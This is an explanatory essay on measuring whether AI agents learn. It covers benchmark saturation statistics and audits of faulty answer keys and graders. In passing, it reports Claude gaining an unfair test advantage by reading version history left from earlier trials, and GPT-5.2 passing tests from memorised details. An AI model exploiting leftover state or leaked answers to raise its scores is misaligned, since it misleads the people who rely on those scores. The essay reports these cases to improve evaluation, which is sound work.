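# Measuring whether AI agents learn, and why one-shot task benchmarks stop telling them apart

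## What a task score records and what learning means for an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. An LLM agent is such a model connected to software that lets it act. It can open files, run commands or search the web, and it uses the results to choose its next step. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and do office work. To compare agents, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way of checking each result. Most agent benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent completes. Measuring whether the agent gets better as it does more of them requires a different kind of test.

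### Model, harness and tools

The model has a narrow role in an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context, the text or images it is given, to an output. The model's weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during training, determine that function. The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any fact it needs about the current job must be in the context unless training left it in the weights.

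The harness is the software that builds this context, carries out the model's actions and keeps any notes. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a typical one as a loop. At the start, the harness writes standing instructions, including a guide to the tools and any memory from past sessions. It then assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the reply is a finished answer, the harness delivers it. If the reply is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. When the accumulated text passes a size limit, the harness shortens the history into a summary so that the agent can continue, a step called compaction.

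The memory in such a system is usually ordinary. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which defines a harness as what gives the model the right context at every step, lists plain text files, searchable logs of notes and small databases. These stores matter here because they are where an agent can keep what it has found out.

Every agent benchmark tests a model and a harness working together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, points out. "System" here means that pair. The choice of harness can change a score substantially. In the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of linked professional assignments, the same six models completed an average of 28% of the assignments in one harness and 17% in another.

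### From single tasks to one number

Anthropic's terms for testing are worth adopting. A task is one problem with defined inputs and a success criterion. A trial is one attempt at a task. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, and a grader is the procedure that scores the agent's performance. For instance, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks the airline's database for the reservation. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives the agent a reported bug from a real software project and then runs the project's tests. The agent passes if its change makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

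One-shot task benchmarks are end-to-end, meaning they score only whether the finished result is correct. If yᵢ is 1 when the agent passes task i and 0 when it fails, the score on N tasks is the average (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers often repeat each task several times and average over the repetitions too. The result estimates pass@1, the chance that the agent succeeds on a single attempt.

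Testers reset everything between trials, so each trial starts with an empty conversation, the original files and no notes. Without a reset, leftover files or a shortage of computer memory can make several trials fail for the same reason, and shared material can also inflate a score. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. Resetting is therefore the right way to measure what an agent can do with a task it hasn't seen before.

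But the reset also deletes anything that could carry over from one task to the next, so a tester could run the tasks in any order and expect the same score. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks in general for treating tasks as isolated, one-shot challenges, which means they cannot test whether an agent applies the lessons of one task to a later one. *PAST-Bench* (2026) adds that even when a system does retain some experience, an isolated-task score combines the effect of that experience with those of the model's ability, the wording of the prompt and the rules for using tools. Two systems can therefore get the same score for quite different reasons.

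### Learning as an update

An agent learns when its earlier experience changes its later performance, for better or worse. If its scores rise only because the tasks become easier, it has not learned.

The *Continual Learning Exam* puts the process into one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θₙ stands for the model's weights before the n-th update, and sₙ for the state the system stores outside the weights, such as memories, saved procedures and notes. The experience eₙ is what the system can learn from: records of its actions, tool results, and any feedback or reward. The update rule Uₙ takes all three and produces new weights and new stored state.

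Nothing in the formula requires both parts to change. Developers usually keep an agent's weights frozen while it is in use, and then the update reduces to

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

An agent of this kind can still learn. Its model computes the same function as before, but the harness builds the context partly out of s, so the function receives a different input and gives a different output. Suppose a coding agent spends half an hour finding out that a project's tests fail unless a database is running, and writes this down in a file. On the next task, the harness puts the file into the context, and the agent starts the database first. The agent's behaviour changed because of information in its context, while its weights stayed the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. The other way to learn, test-time training, changes θ while the system is in use.

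*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) counts an update only if it depends on the agent's experience and has a persistent effect on how the agent acts. This excludes a user's request to answer in French, which the agent follows for the moment without learning anything. The survey also requires some capacity for exploration or learning that the agent starts by itself. That condition suits a survey of agents that redesign themselves, but it is too strict here, because an agent that improves only from the tasks people give it has still learned.

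A frozen agent can learn only if s changes, but a change in s does not guarantee that the agent improves. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts ten at a time and stop at 130 records. The script stayed on disk and the agent reused it in later tasks, so what the agent had stored from experience carried a mistake forward. Across 1,574 runs, those with fixed-limit scripts succeeded 77.2% of the time, against 86.7% for those whose scripts checked that they had retrieved every record. The comparison is observational, so part of the gap may have other causes.

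### Two agents with the same average

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, each attempt three related tasks of equal difficulty, scored out of 100. Neither agent's weights change, but both can keep notes from one task to the next.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Average with a reset before each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

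A and B have the same average over the sequence, so they would tie on a leaderboard that ranks agents by average. A conventional benchmark resets B before every task, so B starts each one as if it were the first and scores 30 to A's 60. Neither result shows that, without resets, B is 30 points ahead by the third task.

The last two columns show the same system run in two ways. In a stateful run, the system keeps what it encountered in earlier tasks, and in a stateless run it starts each task afresh. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score on the same tasks, which is 0 for A and 30 for B. The subtraction is needed because changes in task difficulty also affect the shape of a curve. If the three tasks had grown steadily harder, so that A scored 60, 50 and 40 in stateless runs, A would have a gain of 10 points even though its stateful score stayed at 60. Easier tasks could likewise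 account for some or all of B's rise.

Real systems can score almost the same with resets and still perform differently in continuous sessions, although in the clearest case so far, the difference arose because one system got worse. Froger and colleagues took existing tasks and graders and ran them both with resets and in one continuous session. On a set of personal-assistant tasks with resets, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 70.1%. In continuous sessions, GPT-5.4 stayed within 0.3 points of its reset scores on average over three sets of tasks, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost between 5.3 and 6.3 points on each set. Nobody had designed these tasks to reward learning, so the lack of large gains is not very surprising.

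### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

In an influential 2019 argument, the AI researcher François Chollet observed that AI researchers tend to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks, such as board games. But skill depends heavily on what a system's makers built into it and how much it has practised. With unlimited prior knowledge or training data, a developer can therefore make a system as skilled as the test requires, even if the system can't deal with anything new. For example, a lookup table of every position in noughts and crosses plays that game perfectly but would be useless at any other.

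Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. His definition accounts for the scope of tasks, how far each task departs from what the system has already met, the system's prior knowledge, and the experience it consumed. If two systems reach equal skill over the same scope, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less experience counts as more intelligent. This work led to the ARC-AGI tests, including ARC-AGI-3, which places agents in unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, uses learning efficiency in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

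The rival view judges agents by how useful they are to the people who use them. A firm that uses an agent to settle insurance claims wants them settled correctly, and has no reason to care whether the agent's skill came from quick learning or from a million training examples. ARC Prize cites a popular definition of AGI that reflects this view, "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work", and calls it a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

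That reply concedes a lot, since most buyers want a useful goal. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares definitions of AGI by what each one counts as an achievement, and concludes that the performance, psychometric and skill-acquisition approaches measure separate quantities. Performance definitions such as "better than the average human" also leave open which humans, on which tasks and under what conditions. It is possible to accept Chollet's quantity without his definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

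The dispute over the word "learning" matters less for testing agents than it seems to. If A and B stay in their jobs for ten tasks, with A still scoring 60 and B holding at 90 once it gets there, A averages 60 and B averages 81. A buyer who cares only about results should prefer A for one or two tasks and B for more than three. The buyer can know this only if someone has measured the agents' learning.

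Chollet's definition is also hard to apply, because developers can train the capacity to learn from experience, just as they train any other skill. Froger and colleagues trained a model inside long continuous sessions of assistant tasks, and the model afterwards coped better with accumulated history in software repair, which its training had never included. A steep learning curve in a test may therefore be partly a result of earlier training. Chollet's definition would count that training against the system, but a benchmark run on a commercial model usually can't, because outsiders seldom know how the model was trained.

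### Recall, retries and new releases

Recall is easily mistaken for learning. Several benchmarks of agent memory, including LoCoMo, give a system a long history of conversations and then ask questions about it. The *Continual Learning Exam* argues that such tests check retrieval and reasoning over the history but not whether the retained knowledge improves later work. An agent might correctly answer that the project's tests need a running database, and then start the tests without one. An agent that saves a good script will do better next time even if it cannot answer any questions about the session in which it wrote the script. Learning through stored state depends on retrieving something at the right moment, but the evidence for that learning has to come from performance on the later task.

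Retries raise scores by a different mechanism. If an agent has probability p of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5 and three attempts, this chance is 87.5%, but neither θ nor s has changed, and the agent is no better on the third attempt than on the first.

In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an apparent improvement can come from repeated attempts alone. They gave an agent up to five attempts at each of 100 questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering test that requires combining several facts. The agent kept nothing from its failures, yet its success rate rose from 36% after one attempt to 50% after five. If every question had carried the same 36% chance, five independent attempts would have solved about 89% of them. The smaller rise suggests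 that the agent had almost no chance on many of the questions. When the agent instead wrote down lessons after each failure and read them before the next attempt, it finished at 49%. Without the memory-free comparison, a study could have reported a 13-point improvement from the lessons.

Stored lessons did change results in some cases. Bai and colleagues tested the same lesson-writing method in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a specified product. One small model's success rate within six attempts was 39% with plain retrying and 55% with the lessons. With another model, the lessons lowered the rate from 50% to 46%. Whether lessons help or hurt therefore has to be measured for each system, against retries with the same budget.

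The *Continual Learning Exam* compares runs that allow one submission per assignment with runs that allow a correction after feedback. According to the paper, this comparison measures the combined effect of the feedback and the extra attempt, and isolating the contribution of knowledge carried from task to task would require a matched run that resets the harness to its initial state before each task.

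The remaining confusion, and probably the most common in public discussion, is to treat improvement between model releases as learning. People say that "AI is learning" because a graph goes up. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year, but each point on that graph belongs to a different system. Each new release has new weights, which its developer trained before the test began, and the benchmark resets the system before every task. The developer may have trained those weights on records of earlier agents at work, in which case experience did contribute to later performance. But that learning happened in the developer's training run, and the benchmark score doesn't measure how much experience it took.

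## Surveys of benchmark scores: how often and how fast saturation occurs

The rapid rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified can't continue for long, because no score can pass 100%. The attainable maximum is often somewhat lower, since answer keys contain errors. The distance between a system's score and that maximum is its headroom. As headroom runs out, the best systems bunch together until their scores no longer reliably distinguish them, and researchers then call the benchmark saturated. This usually happens well before any system reaches 100%.

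### Sampling noise near the ceiling

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of some larger body of work, and a different sample of the same size would have produced a slightly different score. If a system would pass a fraction p of all such tasks, the standard error of its score on n of them (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two systems with pass rates p₁ and p₂, it is

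√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

By convention, researchers treat a gap as real when it is at least 1.96 standard errors wide. Two equally good systems would show a gap that wide about one time in 20.

Suppose one system passes 100 of a benchmark's 200 tasks and another passes 130, scoring 50% and 65%. The standard error of the difference is 4.9 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is 3.1 standard errors. A year later, two better systems pass 192 and 196 tasks, scoring 96% and 98%. The standard error has fallen to 1.7 points, but the gap has fallen to 2 points, or 1.2 standard errors. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −1.3 to +5.3 points, so the lower-scoring system may well be the better one.

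From the first pair to the second, the gap shrank by a factor of 7.5 and the noise by a factor of 2.9. Near the ceiling, the noise is roughly proportional to the square root of the failure rate. If both systems halve their failure rates, the gap between them also halves, but the noise falls by only about 30%, so a tester needs twice as many tasks to tell them apart as reliably. A gap between 96% and 98% reaches the conventional significance threshold at about 560 tasks, and a gap between 98% and 99% at about 1,130.

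Comparing the two systems task by task removes some of the noise, since both attempt the same tasks, but not enough here. In the most favourable case, the four tasks that the better system fails are all among the eight that the other one fails. The systems then disagree on four tasks, always in the same direction. Two equally good systems that disagreed on four tasks would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. Running every task several times averages out the luck of single runs, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because the benchmark still has only 200 tasks.

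### A survey of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and their co-workers (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* to find out how common saturation is. They took nearly all of the benchmarks from the technical reports that major developers publish with their models. A further search through 186 highly cited papers on evaluation added two. Most of the 60 are tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics or programming. Only a handful involve agents, including SWE-bench, the customer-service test τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks to do on the command line.

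The survey defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and perform close to the highest level attainable in practice. If models bunch together well below that level, Akhtar and Reuel call this stagnation, which can end when a new kind of model arrives. Their example is the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI test, which has since become saturated. Five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on it in the results that accompany *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model.

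The researchers measured saturation with an index. For each benchmark they took the scores of the five best models from a public leaderboard and divided the spread between first and fifth place by the standard error of a difference. If R is the result, the published values follow the formula

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the spread grows relative to the noise. The table shows five of the benchmarks. The last column is recalculated using the ordinary standard error from the 200-task example.

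| Benchmark | Questions | Spread of top five (points) | R | Index S | Spread in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed questions, regularly replaced) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
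| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

By this index, Akhtar and Reuel found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, or 48%.

That count depends on an unusually cautious estimate of the noise. On MATH-500, the first and fifth models scored 99.2% and 98.2%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points for that difference, but the survey uses 3.4 points. The formula gives the larger value if the 500 questions are treated as only √500, or about 22, independent ones, and the LiveBench figure fits the same rule. Some caution is justified because questions within a benchmark often resemble one another and leaderboards mix results from different test set-ups. But the rule puts LiveCodeBench in the "high" group even though its top five models span 2.9 ordinary standard errors. A conventional test would probably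 have found fewer than 29 saturated benchmarks.

The index also covers only the first half of the definition, because it does not depend on how far scores are from the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest value in the table, yet its leading models scored about 79%, and the researchers describe this case as stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore distinguish between models again without any change to their questions.

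Saturation isn't a problem when a benchmark is a sound test of a well-defined skill and the best models all reach the top because they have that skill. The benchmark has then served its purpose, and its owners can retire it. Akhtar and Reuel consider a saturated benchmark with known faults the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude from it that a question about AI's abilities is settled.

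### Which properties go with saturation

The researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, covering task design, data construction and evaluation format. These include who wrote the questions, how many there are, which languages they are in, whether the answers are public and whether the questions follow a template. The researchers started with five hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster.

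| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than those with hidden test data | No reliable difference |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | A difference in the raw figures, which disappears after adjustment for age |
| Human-written benchmarks hold out longer than synthetic or mixed ones | Some support: expert curation goes with resilience |
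| Multiple-choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference (28 closed, 31 open) |
| Older and more popular benchmarks saturate faster | True of age; popularity adds nothing reliable once age is in the model |

The paper also tests whether templated questions saturate faster, and finds no reliable effect.

A statistical model combining the properties accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. The most consistent associations were that older benchmarks were more saturated and benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Expert curation is harder to judge because the paper's abstract describes it as a source of resilience, but it isn't among the consistent effects in the joint analysis. It is probably best treated as a promising lead. Neither the abstract nor the joint analysis supports hiding test data as a way to prevent saturation.

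The result for test size is partly true by construction, because the index depends on the standard error, which depends on the number of questions. Under the √n rule, a benchmark with four times as many questions and the same scores would have an index of S² instead of S, so LiveCodeBench's index would fall from 0.77 to 0.59. Larger tests do separate systems better, but this follows from the arithmetic and doesn't take a survey to establish.

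The cause of the result for age is less certain. The researchers attribute it to exposure, meaning that developers tune their models against the same test year after year, and the questions or close copies of them end up in training data. But the older a benchmark is, the more AI in general has improved since its makers chose the difficulty. Current models would very likely saturate a reading test from 2019 on the first attempt, even if it had been kept secret until today.

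Benchmarks with hidden answers don't last longer than those with public ones, which is some evidence against leaked answers as the main cause of saturation. Developers could still have trained on similar questions, though. Akhtar and Reuel point out that hiding the test data doesn't prevent this once the general character of the questions is known.

A survey like this can't show which of these explanations is correct. It covers 60 benchmarks, each observed only once, and many of their properties occur together. For instance, the multilingual benchmarks are also the newer ones, which is why the apparent benefit of many languages disappeared. With so few benchmarks and so many properties, a statistical model that closely fits these 60 will predict new ones less well. To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers would need something closer to an experiment, such as writing one pool of questions,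 publishing a random half, and testing new models on both halves for several years.

### Two dated series

The survey is a snapshot, so it shows how many benchmarks had saturated but not how long each one took. Measuring that requires dated scores. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, these scores cover the whole rise to saturation. GPT-4 scored 38.8% when the benchmark appeared in November 2023. The survey's five best models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. When GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI listed six models that scored between 92.6% and 96.0%.

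Researchers then built tests meant to last longer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) came out in January 2025, when the best model answered 8% of its questions correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), published in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at that time scored 2.5%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

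| Benchmark | First score | Latest score | Months between | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) | 22 | 3.0 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 | 3.0 |

The two averages agree by coincidence, and neither is a forecast. The latest result on Humanity's Last Exam comes from a model that could use tools, so the tools may account for part of the rise.

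Progress was also uneven. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it listed Astra at 57.2% on the exam with tools and three Anthropic models between 63.6% and 65.0%. If each model answered all 2,500 questions, the spread among the three Anthropic models was about one standard error. Fable 5.2 then ended this small case of stagnation by scoring 9 points higher than the best of them. The three earlier scores alone could have suggested that the exam was close to saturation.

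Neither benchmark has reached its ceiling. The *Remote Labor Index* still clearly separates the leading systems. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. But scores are capped at 100%, so an agent that matches the professional on every project would score the same as one that does far better work.

How fast benchmarks saturate matters to anyone who writes them into rules. Akhtar and Reuel note that governments already rely on benchmarks, citing Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with models that pose systemic risk. They warn that regulators often can't revise a fixed list of tests as quickly as the tests become outdated. They recommend that anyone who reports a peak score also report its uncertainty and how close together the top scores are. They also suggest publishing separate scores for subskills, which can reveal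 differences that an average hides. These scores are noisier because each is based on fewer tasks. For example, a 200-task benchmark divided evenly into ten subskills has only 20 tasks for each.

### The case for harder and newer tasks

Writing harder tasks and replacing them often is the obvious response to saturation, and there is good evidence that it works. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol are only 1.4 points apart on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's results. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer science test for agents, they score 64.6% and 22.4%. So a benchmark with enough headroom can reveal a large difference between the two models. The original Terminal-Bench, released in April 2025, had reached version 4.0 by the time Astra launched, and six models' scores on that version ranged from 19.1% to 57.9%.

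The best single example is ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. The benchmark could still tell those two models apart, but it could not measure any improvement beyond Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was also concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the old vulnerabilities or their solutions in training. OpenAI therefore built a new internal version from 20 serious vulnerabilities, all from June to August 2026, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

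On the new version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI says Sol's score was artificially low because the benchmark stopped each attempt after 300 turns, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The fairer gap is 27.5 points, compared with 21.5 on the old version. Twenty vulnerabilities is a small sample, but even if each counts as only one pass-or-fail result, the gap is about 2.1 standard errors.

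This field also seems likely to keep supplying new test material, since researchers keep finding new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had results on the summer's batch by September 1. A defender of one-shot benchmarks could reasonably argue that saturation is a maintenance problem, and that test owners should collect new tasks every few months, make them harder as models improve, and rerun older models for comparison. I see no general objection to this in the ExploitBench results, and quite a lot of encouragement, if the goal is only to learn which system is currently better at a given job.

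Replacing a benchmark's questions removes leaked answers, but it adds headroom only if the new questions are harder. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly, and it still has the highest saturation index in the table above. Scores on a new edition also can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't show how much of the old score came from contamination, because the newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. Some of them may not permit a full attack under the test's conditions. OpenAI warns that 100% may therefore be out of reach, so the headroom above 39.0% is unknown.

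Harder tasks also don't help a benchmark measure learning. Suppose a tester gives harder tasks to agents A and B from the earlier example, and their scores with resets fall from 60 and 30 to 30 and 15. The benchmark now has much more headroom and still ranks A first, but it still doesn't show B's ability to improve.

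## Audits of answer keys and graders: the limits of human annotation

Harder tasks are also harder for people to mark. Before an end-to-end benchmark can score an agent, someone has to write each task, work out a correct answer or a set of tests, and choose a grader to check the agent's result against them. Researchers call this work annotation, and any mistake in it affects every later score. Such mistakes matter little while agents fail most of the tasks, but they can account for most of the remaining failures once agents score close to the maximum.

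### How grading errors cap a score

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and its answer key is wrong on 10 of them. An agent that answers every question correctly will score 95%, the highest score possible with only correct answers. An agent that scores 98% will rank above it, but must have given at least six of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it made the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, or because it saw the key in training.

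There are other ways to mark an agent wrongly. An ambiguous task may have several reasonable answers when the key contains only one. Tests can be so strict that they reject working solutions, or so loose that they accept broken ones. A grader may also fail to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Let a be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, f the share of its valid solutions that the grader rejects, and g the share of its invalid solutions that the grader accepts. The expected score is

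S = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

If a grader rejects a fraction f of correct solutions and accepts a fraction g of incorrect ones, an agent that solves every task scores 1 − f. If two agents solve fractions a₁ and a₂ of the tasks, and f and g are the same for both, their scores differ by (a₁ − a₂)(1 − f − g). The two kinds of error can cancel out in an average score, but both narrow the gap between agents.

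The formula also shows that wrongly rejected solutions make up a larger share of an agent's lost points as the agent improves. If f = 5% and g = 0, an agent that solves 60% of the tasks scores 57%, and only 3 of the 43 points it loses are for valid solutions. An agent that solves 98% scores 93.1%, and 4.9 of the 6.9 points it loses are for valid solutions. Anyone who studies the second agent's failures to find out what it can't do will mostly be studying faults in the benchmark. Even an agent that solved every task would score only 95%. The definition of saturation that Akhtar and Reuel use allows for a ceiling below 100%.

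### Tests that reject working code

Three experts reviewed every candidate task for SWE-bench Verified before its release, but serious faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited.

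In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description did not specify. One test file imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

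About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. If they were all strictly impossible and the other tasks were sound, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for legitimate improvement. OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. An agent that has already seen what the tests require can therefore score higher than the task descriptions alone would allow.

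OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A parallel review by engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

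Agents can pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a pass rate of 80.3% includes at least 10 points from broken tasks. Some of those points probably come from loose tests. The engineers named loose tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review found them in only 4.1%. An audit that starts from failed tasks, as the SWE-bench Verified audit did, will tend to miss loose tests because they let wrong solutions pass.

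### An automated audit

Most benchmark makers cannot afford five or six engineers per task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the first pass instead. Its tool, BenchGuard, gives a model four things for each task: the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the software environment. The model works out what the instruction requires, then checks each of the other parts against those requirements. It treats two findings as duplicates if one repair would fix both, and merges them. Each finding comes with a severity, a confidence level and the supporting lines of code, so that an expert can decide whether it is real.

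The method works because many faults show up only when two parts of a task are compared. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instruction specifies a heart recording sampled at 1,000 Hz, but the reference solution reads a different file, sampled at 100 Hz. In another, the agent must list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searches the list for the drug's ordinary name, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review.

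| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with faults | Who confirmed the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 12 (12%) | The benchmark's authors |
| BIXBench Verified-50 (bioinformatics) | 50 | 17 (34%) | Independent experts, who had revised these tasks themselves |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding programs from scratch) | 200 | 45 (23%), likely faults only | The maintainers, so far only in part |

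The figure for ScienceAgentBench is a minimum because it counts only the faults the audit found, so it can't show how many BenchGuard misses. BIXBench is a better test of that because the experts made their revisions independently. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of them exactly, and the best single model identified 13. A language model did the matching, and the researchers then checked every exact match by hand.

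The audit of all 50 tasks cost less than $15, but many of its findings were doubtful. The five models reported 383 findings, including duplicates, and 272 of them matched none of the experts' revisions. The researchers sorted through these in under an hour and kept 24 strong suspicions, which covered five distinct problems. BenchGuard is therefore a cheap way to decide where experts should look, but it doesn't replace their review.

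Of the 24 issues the experts found, 21 were instructions that omitted necessary information. The researchers suggest that people who write a solution come to see their own choices as obvious and forget to state them. In one BIXBench task, the reference program silently discards two samples, but the instruction never says to do so. All five models flagged this omission, which the expert reviewers had missed.

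### Graders less able than the agent

Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, because a correct answer can take many forms. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compared two such graders on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician first reviewed every problem, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for this kind of grading. Some of the tagged problems, for example, asked for a proof when the answer key held only a short final answer.

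Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems. Both the benchmark's own grader, Omni-Judge, and GPT-5 mini, a newer general-purpose model, marked the answers. Switching to GPT-5 mini changed the ranking and moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and another 3.9 points higher. So f and g differ between models, and a weak grader can change the order of models on a leaderboard as well as narrow the gaps between their scores.

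The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these and set aside 14 in which the problem or its reference answer was faulty. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mainly because it treated equal expressions as different. For example, one reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 gave the equivalent n(n + 1)/3, rounded up, and Omni-Judge marked it wrong.

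A better grader can still mark a correct answer wrong if the key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, but GPT-5 mini, as grader, marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct. Both graders also penalised replies that pointed out faulty questions. In 28 problems with a missing picture, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

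The results support a weaker conclusion than the paper's title, which suggests that a grader has to be as able as the agent it marks. When the answer key was correct, GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5, was right in nearly all of the disputes over GPT-5's answers. Comparing an answer with a correct key is usually much easier than finding the answer. The grader's ability matters more when the comparison itself requires mathematics, or when there is no short answer to compare.

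In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), automated graders disagreed with a human grader in 121 of 1,000 cases about whether a written proof should pass. A stronger model regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier marks, and agreed with the automated graders on 18 of them. This makes the human marks a shaky standard, though it doesn't establish that the human was wrong in all 18 cases.

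Tests of memory have similar faults. *LazyMem* (2026) includes an audit of 314 questions from LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations. The automatic grader made 294 mistakes in 3,768 marks, and 293 of them were rejections of correct answers. The reference answer was wrong for 19 questions, or 6%, which is close to the rate in the 200-question example.

### Physicists' errors in *TheoPhysEval*

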